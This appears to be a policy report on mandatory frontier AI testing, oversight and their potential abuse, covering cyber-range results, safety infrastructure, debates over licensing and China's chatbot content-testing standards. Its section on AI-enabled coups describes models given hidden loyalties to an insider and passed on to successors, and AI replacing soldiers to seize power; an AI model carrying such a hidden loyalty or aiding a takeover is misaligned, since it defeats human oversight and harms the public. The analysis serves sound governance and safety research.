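# Mandatory AI Testing and Oversight, and the Risk of Their Use for Oppression

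## What AI testing and oversight consist of, and how they can be abused

AI testing and oversight means finding out what powerful AI models can do, deciding whether the public may use them, and monitoring how people use them afterwards. Governments do some of this work and leave some to developers or outside evaluators. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for an American federal framework, lists the dangers that usually justify this work, including cyberattacks, the misuse of biology, and AI systems that act on their own. A country's safety infrastructure consists of the laws, agencies, tests, reporting duties, monitoring systems and technical controls it sets up against such dangers.

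Suppose a parliament wants an agency to stop the release of any AI model that could help someone make a pathogen. The agency will need staff who can test models, access to models before release, and the legal power to block them. A minister who dislikes how a model describes the last election could use the same staff and powers against it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had been blocked for safety or for politics, because officials have sound reasons to keep the details of dangerous capabilities secret. The wording of a statute cannot remove this risk by itself, and weakening the agency until nobody could abuse it would also leave it unable to stop the pathogen model.

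Dean Ball, an American policy writer, illustrated the difficulty with a parable in *Leviathan Waking* (2026). A government bans a company's drug indefinitely, and it is unclear whether the government wants a remedy for one side effect, a solution to all side effects, or an apology from people it finds disobedient. The parable was Ball's interpretation of the US government's restrictions in 2026 on a model from the AI company Anthropic. He may have misjudged the government's motives, but an official who acts on safety grounds without stating a standard does leave others guessing what the official wants.

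### Why governments want testing now

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, published results from its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use to see whether a model can break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing this one, called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the purpose was to learn whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself.

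OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The pace of progress is as important as these results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

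Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version therefore cannot expect the same success against a real company. The figure measured without safeguards is still the more useful one for a government, because it indicates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards.

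According to Constantin, the institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the results became public on 1 December. The test had taken five months to build, and the new models beat it on first use. A range that every new model solves can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, so an agency that relies on such tests has to keep building harder ones.

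Other tests can still measure improvement in the strongest models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, measured attacks on real software and hardware and found that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" class.

Criminals are already using AI, though mostly not the newest models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The centre blames widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access, and says the attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses. A pre-release check on the next frontier model would do little about those attacks, but it is useful for warning defenders before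 a much stronger tool spreads.

### The five parts of safety infrastructure

Safety infrastructure has five parts: tests, reports to an agency, power over release, monitoring of users, and control of chips. A country can adopt some without the others. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that the debate treats AI as one object of governance when it is a set of layers, and that once people stop separating the layers, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. Separating them is good advice for a designer, although the parts depend on one another, since a decision about release is guesswork without test results.

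**Tests.** Zero Energy is a capability test: it measures whether a model can do something dangerous. A content test examines what a model says on a subject, for instance whether it criticises the government. The two can share staff, software and early access to the model. But whether a simulated network falls in a capability test doesn't depend on the tester's politics, whereas in a content test somebody has to decide in advance which answer about a massacre or an election counts as a pass. A government can use capability tests to warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of attack. China's regulator already uses content tests to make sure that chatbots don't discuss the ruling party's crimes.

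Developers may have to report their test results, safety plans and accidents to an agency. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all contain transparency provisions, and Dean Ball sees these converging (Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). An agency that hears of a failure at one company can warn the others. Reporting becomes repressive when officials also ask about customers, for example which newspapers use the model and what their reporters ask it.

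**Power over release.** In pre-release review, a government agency or an approved evaluator examines a model before the public can use it. If the agency can also block release, it can hold a dangerous model until the developer fixes it. The argument for doing so is strongest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies. But an agency could also use this power to delay a model until after an election. American courts view prior restraint, a government ban on speech or publication before it happens, with great suspicion. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It is less clear how far that suspicion protects the release of an AI model.

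**Monitoring of users.** Developers watch for people who try to misuse their models. OpenAI's *path to astra*, for example, describes applying stricter refusals to accounts that the company judges to be higher risk and monitoring more of their activity. This is a reasonable way to catch someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking conversations, but it can be abused by changing who counts as "higher risk". A government that could put strike organisers into that category could use the company's system to surveil them, without building or paying for its own.

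**Control of chips.** Training and running frontier models take large numbers of specialised chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into those chips or their firmware that reports on, limits or verifies how people use them. It could reveal that smugglers had moved chips to a country under an arms embargo. If it included a remote switch, a government could also use it to shut down the computers of a university or company that had fallen out of favour.

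### What counts as oppression

In this report, oppression means censorship, surveillance of lawful conduct, punishment of opponents, and selective denial of access to AI. Each needs to be defined with some care because it resembles a legitimate practice.

Censorship closely resembles ordinary safety filtering. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that the same engineering can make a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb or refuse to discuss a historical event. In their view, whether the system serves safety or oppression depends on who sets its values. They propose treating a system as misused if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. The human-rights standard is more useful for judging a government, because a state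 that wants to watch its critics can first make criticism a crime, and the surveillance would then be lawful under national law.

A government can punish opponents without prosecuting them. An agency can investigate a company whose founder backed the other party, or demand an extra round of tests from that company alone. Either step delays the company, even if the agency finds nothing wrong.

Selective denial of access is the least familiar of the four, and it will matter more as people depend more on AI for their work. Developers already give different people different models, often for good reason. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme with two tiers for security professionals. In testing, the upper-tier model responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as developing exploit chains, compared with 1.5% for the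 standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a programme would become oppressive if a government decided who belonged in the upper tier and kept out the security staff of opposition newspapers. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such exclusion much harder to hide.

These are practices, and democracies engage in them too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems from design to deployment in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They looked for six characteristics:

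- force concentrated in the executive;
- weakened accountability;
- safeguards that exist only for show;
- control of information;
- intimidation before any offence;
- the exclusion of particular groups.

Both the democracies and the autocracies had features that enable these characteristics, in different combinations. These included repurposing administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and human overseers whose role was only nominal. The systems studied included licence-plate readers and facial-recognition vans, but none was a regime for testing frontier models, and the researchers chose them partly because public documents about them existed. The study is therefore good evidence that democratic institutions alone do not prevent such practices, but weak evidence about how often a testing regime would go wrong.

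### Three routes to abuse

The most obvious route to abuse is a regime built for repression from the start. Ball and Hackemann note that a state can require people to use approved models and ban the alternatives without developing any model of its own. Internal safeguards achieve little in such a regime, since the people who would enforce them wrote the rules. Any pressure has to come from outside, for example from developers who refuse to supply the market or users who find other models.

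A sound regime can also fall to a later government. This is capture in its political form: the statute stays the same and the people who apply it change. Vague language makes it easy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, worries that a power-hungry leader could redefine a term such as "catastrophic risk" to suit himself, and he would rather see governments regulate specific destructive uses than the technology as a whole. Dean Ball's concern, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, is with the number of people deciding. He thinks that a small circle of officials who know little of the context will make brittle policy. (Ball was joining OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer.)

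Few countries have independent bodies that could resist a new government. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data up to September 2025. Some 126 governments showed a commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 countries had built independent oversight bodies, and fewer than one government in five disclosed its own use of AI. The index covers AI policy in general, so it cannot show how well an agency that tests frontier models would resist a new government. But it suggests that a country writing a testing law today will usually have to create an independent oversight body too.

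Function creep, the spread of a power or tool from its original purpose to others, can happen without a change of government and often without bad intent. When a new problem arises, officials find it easier to use a tool they already have than to get a new law passed. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an American example from outside the testing rules. The label "supply chain risk" was meant as a defence against foreign spies, but the US military used it against a domestic company during a dispute over contract terms. The essay openly takes Anthropic's side, and the episode could equally be called retaliation, since creep and capture overlap in practice. They still call for different protections, because an independent board may stop a new minister yet approve every extension its staff propose, one sensible-looking step at a time. Narrow purposes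 written into the law, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them, protect better against creep.

### When companies capture the regime

Companies can also capture an oversight regime. This usually leads to tests that are too easy, or to rules so expensive to follow that only the largest developers can afford them. The public gets less safety than it was promised and fewer models to choose from, but people aren't imprisoned for mocking the president, as they might be under an oppressive government.

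AI developers have the opportunity to shape the rules that will govern them. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its federal blueprint the day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published his own recommendations, which cover public safety regulation and the balance of power between state and society. None of this amounts to regulatory capture. The developers know their systems better than anyone in government does, and legislators who refused to hear from them would write worse laws. But the developers' involvement gives readers of any bill reason to ask which of its provisions a small competitor could meet.

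Measures that protect testing from capture by the government can make it easier for developers to capture. One popular proposal would move testing from government to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to check whether developers meet safety standards. This would make it harder for a new minister to dictate results. But Truth on the Market doubts that such bodies would be truly independent. If developers choose and pay their own examiners, they will gain some of the influence that the minister loses.

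## Whether testing should be mandatory

A government that wants to know how dangerous a new AI model is can order the developer to test it, ask the developer to test it, or do neither. The choice is hard to debate because "mandatory testing" can mean several different duties. A law might require a developer to run certain tests, give the results to an agency, let outsiders repeat the tests, or wait for permission before release. Most opponents object chiefly to waiting for permission, and several would accept some of the other duties.

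American policy on this has gone back and forth within three years. President Biden's 2023 order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government their plans and what their red teams (testers who attack a model to find its faults) had discovered. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In June 2026, he issued a new order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators (Koonin, *Regulating AI Development*, 2026). The new order forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

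### What voluntary testing leaves to the company

A developer that tests its own model just before a launch decides which tests to run, when to stop, and which results to publish. A bad result may cost it months of sales. Hatheway (2026) adds in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that few outsiders could check the work, because private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of its hacking ability, the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and executives at another company might have released it.

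Hatheway gives no example of a company burying a bad result, so her argument rests on incentives. There is better evidence of how much latitude companies have had. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that even the 2023 order did not specify which tests companies had to run or which capabilities they had to report. In their own safety frameworks, companies promise to respond when a model reaches some dangerous capability, but they often leave that capability vague. As of September 2025, Anthropic expected to reach its fourth safety level within two years but had not specified what would put a model in it, so nobody outside the company could have judged whether a model had reached that level.

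Hatheway compares AI with medicines, where companies run their own clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration decides what the trials have to show. The comparison supports legal standards for company testing, but her further proposal, a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and funding, needs a separate argument. Koonin thinks the comparison fails altogether, because a drug has a known composition and a mechanism that scientists can test, while people can put a model to almost any use. He's right that no test can certify a model as safe. But a test can show whether a model breaks into networks, and a law could require such tests without certifying models as safe.

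The best argument for keeping tests voluntary is that much of the cooperation already exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An agency that cannot compel anyone also has less power to abuse, and it can replace an outdated test without amending a regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a middle course: the law would require transparency first, and legislators would use the evidence to write stricter rules later. He worries that detailed rules written too early would produce "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that by his own estimate powerful AI is only a year or two away, which leaves legislators little time for the second step.

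Voluntary testing is also weakest when it would be most useful. A company with an alarming result and a rival about to launch can decline to share its model, and CAISI has no power to insist. Mandatory testing before release would close that gap, but only at one point in a model's life. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objects that a laboratory test before release is a single point of intervention, and cites CAISI's own view that monitoring after release is crucial. Intervening at more points would catch more problems but also give officials more opportunities to interfere.

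### Bostrom's argument for prevention

The most far-reaching case for compulsory controls comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it concerns technology in general. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reasons roughly as follows:

1. Inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.
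2. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, but through luck and not through careful policy.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
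4. If technology keeps developing, it may at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. This is the vulnerable world hypothesis. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.
5. Leaving that condition would take extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both.

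Bostrom supports the second step by imagining that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, and enforced these measures with informants and police raids. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because civil order collapses in the pessimistic one.

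Most of the argument is spent ruling out gentler remedies before the fifth step. Censorship can only delay the danger at best. Deterrence doesn't work on people who don't mind dying. Reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps surprisingly little. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, and halving the pool would seldom bring it below that number.

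The remaining option is surveillance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers watch any feed that looks suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. A state might have only hours or days of warning about a new danger, so it would need to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby.

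Bostrom admits that such a surveillance system could bring tyranny. It could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and a captured world government might end political progress for good. Even on standby, the system would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what the task requires, but he doesn't claim that it could work in practice. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also declines to judge whether the surveillance would be worth having overall, a qualification that people leave out when they cite the paper as a recommendation of mass surveillance.

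The paper gives AI testing only limited direct support. Bostrom counts risk assessment among the weak remedies because it lowers risk only if it leads to further action. For example, finding that a model can break into hospital networks doesn't protect any hospital until someone acts on the finding. But he also describes an early period in which a dangerous technology still requires rare equipment, so screening a small group of users gains time. Frontier AI is in a similar position because few companies can train the strongest models. Testing those companies' models is far less intrusive than watching billions of people, and it could make such surveillance less necessary. The benefit largely ends once anyone can download a dangerous model.

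The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also warned that extreme cases make bad law. His first point is weaker now for hacking, because models improved quickly on the British government's cyber ranges during 2026, but those ranges are simulations and Hanson was asking about real damage. His second point still applies, because a legislator who designs a testing agency with the destruction of cities in mind will be tempted to give it powers that hacking tools alone would not justify.

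### Licensing, ownership and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open-source software, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such powers could do more harm than the models. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, enforced by a supervisory authority or by licences. He begins by comparing a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used for harm. He argues that a regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them a great advantage over everyone else.

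Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, that advantage will become intolerable. Rich organisations will train their own models, others will steal copies or bribe people for them, and ambitious people will seek jobs wherever the full models are. A licensing board would be an obvious target for capture because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. The state would eventually have to police personal computers to stop unlicensed training over the internet. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses, hold people liable for harm, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that defenders have them too.

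The argument is strong against requiring a licence to develop models but much weaker against requiring tests, because its first step doesn't apply to testing. An agency that requires a hacking test, and publishes a warning if the model does well, guarantees nothing and need not keep the model from anyone. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot itself do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But development and use are harder to separate in practice. A company can use a model internally before any public release, and releasing an open-weight model makes it available to every possible user at once. In 2023 Howard could argue that there was still time to wait and learn, and he cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. The pace of the British results makes that argument much harder to rely on.

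Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues instead against government ownership of AI companies. Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes in them. He argues that firms discover which ideas work by competing, and that government ownership would put officials in charge of choosing firms, technical solutions and acceptable applications. He sees dangers to speech and freedom as well as to innovation.

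Opponents of testing laws can use only part of this argument. Thierer prefers "generally applicable regulations" to ownership, and a law that requires every frontier developer to run the same hacking test fits that description. His distrust of officials who pick winners does apply to testing, because a government that owned half of one developer and tested its rivals would profit whenever a rival's test went badly. Legislators who want both public stakes and public testing would at least have to assign them to separate bodies.

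### Do powers always widen?

Much of this opposition rests on a prediction that a modest state power over AI will grow into a large one. Howard thinks the path to centralised control may be impossible to reverse. He cites a comparison with leaded petrol, which made money and so stayed in use for decades after people knew it was poisonous.

The American record doesn't fit a simple version of the prediction, because federal duties shrank between 2023 and mid-2026. The 2023 reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. A December 2025 order was then meant to override state AI laws, and according to Koonin the voluntary framework of June 2026 was a reduced version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn. This offers little reassurance about statutes, though, because repealing one takes a majority in the legislature, while a president can revoke an executive order alone. An agency created by statute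 also acquires staff and a budget, and companies that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep rules that burden their new competitors.

A government can restrict AI models even without a testing law, which weakens the case for protecting liberty by not having one. In June 2026, the month of the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. Without a testing statute, no published test limited when the government could act. A law specifying which test results justify intervention might expand officials' formal powers but reduce their power in practice, provided that courts hold them to it.

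The prediction that mandatory testing leads to licensing is a reasonable warning, but the record does not show that every testing duty ends that way. Powers over AI have grown and shrunk with the people in office, so it is sensible to give a testing duty narrow purposes and an expiry date, on the assumption that an unfriendly government will inherit it.

### The danger of too little oversight

Opponents of mandatory testing usually see the state as the threat to liberty, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, including some at AI companies, could use advanced AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a would-be ruler no longer needs their consent.

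The report describes three ways this could happen. First, a head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Second, an insider at a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but would act for the insider when needed. The model might help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, and a military that bought those successors would have systems loyal to the insider. Third, a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models could use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

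Davidson and his co-authors recommend outside audits, in which auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties and check who inside the company uses the strongest systems and for what. They also want developers to share information about capabilities and give several independent groups access to them, so that nobody has a monopoly. Their argument concerns systems more capable than those that existed when they wrote, and no such coup has happened. But it undermines the idea that leaving developers alone is the safe choice for liberty. Howard's worry about insiders with the full model leads to the same conclusion, although he favors a different policy.

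Ordinary capability tests would miss much of this danger. A model that shows no hacking ability may still be secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need to see training data and records of internal use while the company is still using the model privately, before any release. This power is more intrusive than pre-release testing, and it could itself serve a coup. A president who feared disloyal AI companies could send in auditors loyal to himself and describe this as protection against a takeover. The remedy therefore depends on having several auditors who answer to different authorities.

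### Resilience in place of control

Some researchers think both camps pay too much attention to the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, a policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail, and society needs defences that work when attackers have good AI. They call resilience the most neglected of those defences. It would include measures such as patching hospital computers faster or keeping spare capacity in the power grid.

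Securing the systems that attackers target has an advantage for liberty that the other positions lack, because it gives no official a say over what a chatbot may discuss. A patched hospital network resists an attack from any model, foreign or domestic, tested or untested. Better security also deals with misuse that cannot be detected from the request alone. A marketer and a thief might make the same request for a persuasive email from a bank, but the bank and the email provider can see where the message came from and where its links lead.

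Kapoor and Narayanan have opposed controls on models for some years. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they warned that licences would give AI companies even more influence over policy, and they preferred to have academics, companies and nonprofits build and evaluate the strongest models. Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Neither work argues against all testing. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor's joint article with writers who expect much faster change, recommends requiring developers to be transparent and having independent auditors examine them. Someone who holds the resilience view can therefore support compulsory testing,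 as long as nobody treats it as the main defence.

Koonin reaches a similar policy from a different starting point. He thinks no country can stop others from developing AI, because a model leaves no physical trace like a uranium plant's, and a company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its model openly. He rejects mandatory approval before release, but he would require American developers to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to show them confidentially to a government body, which could demand fixes. He also wants to harden infrastructure, keep American companies at the frontier, negotiate narrow international agreements and fund research into how models work internally.

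The resilience position doesn't address three problems. First, some harms spread faster than the defences against them. A hospital can install a software patch in a day, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and give to a whole population. Koonin recommends checking orders for synthetic DNA, which helps, but he also notes that AI may design dangerous sequences that database screening would miss. Second, the developer may be the source of the harm. Stronger hospitals and power grids don't protect against a hidden loyalty in a model that the army is about to buy. Third, defenders need information about new threats. A hospital cannot prepare for an attack it doesn't know is possible, and tests of new models are one of the few sources of early warning.

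The 2025 essay's view of AI may also be wrong. A critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular partly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring changes of a different order. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence on their side. In their trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Unfortunately, hacking is close to a task with a checkable answer, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

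### What would settle the disagreement

Supporters of mandatory testing need cases in which an outside tester found a danger that the developer had missed or not reported, and someone acted differently as a result. Developers' incentives suggest that such cases are likely, but a few documented ones would be far more persuasive. Supporters also have to show that the law would reach the developers who matter. A requirement that binds five cooperative American companies but misses a comparable foreign open-weight model would impose most of the burden for a fraction of the benefit.

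Those who want testing to stay voluntary should be able to point to a company that shared a damaging result when it could have kept quiet, preferably with a competitor close behind. Five signed agreements show that companies will cooperate when they have little to lose by it. If one of these companies withdrew a model from testing and suffered no consequence, that would seriously weaken the case for voluntary testing.

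Howard's side would have to show that testing itself, and not only licensing, causes the harm. It would be good evidence if small developers left the market because of a reporting duty, or if an agency began by testing models for hacking ability and moved on to testing their political answers. For his argument to count against testing, Thierer would need to explain why a uniform test gives officials the kind of discretion that ownership does. Bostrom would need evidence that a particular technology is close to making mass destruction easy and that narrower measures would not contain it.

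Proponents of resilience would have to show that, for each serious danger, defenders can be ready before attackers have the capability. That looks achievable for many kinds of software attack but doubtful for a new pathogen, so a compulsory test limited to a few dangers like new pathogens has a better case than either a general licence or no duty at all. Anthropic has proposed that an agency should also be able to block a release, but that is a separate decision, since a government can require the test and publish a warning without that power.

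## Deciding what the tests measure

A law that requires testing has to state what the tests are for. The choice between capability tests and content tests probably matters more than any other in the law to how easily a later government could abuse it.

Outsiders can check the result of a capability test such as the Zero Energy range. A minister might hide or exaggerate the result, but another laboratory with a copy of the range could expose him by rerunning the test. In a content test, a second laboratory could confirm that a chatbot had called an election rigged, but not that the answer deserved to fail, because whoever controls the test decides which answers pass.

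The two kinds of test also lead developers to change different things. If a model does alarmingly well on a hacking test, its developer can restrict hacking requests without most users noticing. Failing a content test means the developer has to change what the model tells everyone who raises the subject.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that capability tests miss much of the harm from AI because they examine a model by itself, while harm comes from the way people, organisations and software interact. Long conversations with a chatbot, for instance, can wear down its safety training. The criticism is fair, and it makes content tests tempting. The essay recommends assessing particular uses with the help of outside experts. Legislators who instead try to close the gap with a broad clause on harmful outputs would let the agency decide which answers are acceptable.

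### A chatbot's path through China's system

China has built a large system of content tests, and its published rules are specific enough to show how the system would apply to a single product. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The main regulation, in force since August 2023, is available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers only services offered to the public, so it doesn't apply if the company just develops the model and uses it internally.

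Once the chatbot is public, Article 4 requires the company to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The chatbot must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine social stability. The same article forbids discrimination and violations of privacy. Under Article 14, the company must stop illegal content, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service illegally.

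Article 17 adds a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This looks like simple registration. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes something more demanding. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. By their account, the company goes through roughly these steps:

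1. It files its algorithm in a register that dates from 2022, which is largely a formality.
2. It makes a second, harder filing for large models. This includes its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It creates accounts so that provincial officials, or agencies working for them, can test the chatbot before launch.
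4. If the officials are dissatisfied, it retrains the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

The CAC does not publish what officials ask in the third step, though every insider whom Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces a Financial Times passage in which an employee of a Hangzhou company says a CAC team carried out its audit in the company's conference room. The company failed, and the reason "wasn't very clear". It asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. A company that doesn't know which answer made it fail has a strong reason to censor more than the rules require.

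Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which is closer to what Bit Wise's interviewees described. The result is de facto licensing, because a company cannot safely launch a chatbot without approval, even though no article requires it. The interviewees contradicted each other on details, including whether the company or the regulator starts the second filing, and the procedure was still changing.

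The register is also a clear case of function creep. The 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launch. The 2023 regulation refers back to those rules in nearly the same words, yet officials now use the filing to inspect chatbots before launch. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

### The numbers in the standards

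Two documents explain how the company should assess itself. The first, TC260-003, is a technical document from February 2024, named after the national cybersecurity standards committee that issued it. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces it in translation. The second, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

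Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups: eight violations of socialist core values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven risks to other people's rights, and two risks of inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The first group covers dangers that most governments recognise, such as promoting terrorism, but it also contains bans that protect the regime, such as those on harming the national image and inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. It also includes "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which lets the state forbid a new subject without amending the standard.

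The quantities are nearly the same in both:

| Material | Minimum size | Sample to check | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | – | Weekly updates |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
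| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The keyword library only has to cover the first two groups of risks, with extra weight on politics: it needs at least 200 keywords for each political risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company must update both the general questions and the questions to refuse every month. Testing agencies also have to update hacking tests, but they do so to make the tests harder, while an update to a keyword library can change what people may discuss.

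The limit on refusals prevents a company from avoiding offence by making its chatbot decline every question about China. The questions that the chatbot must answer cover the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must still be free of the listed risks. Together, the two requirements push a company to have its chatbot give approved answers on these subjects instead of staying silent.

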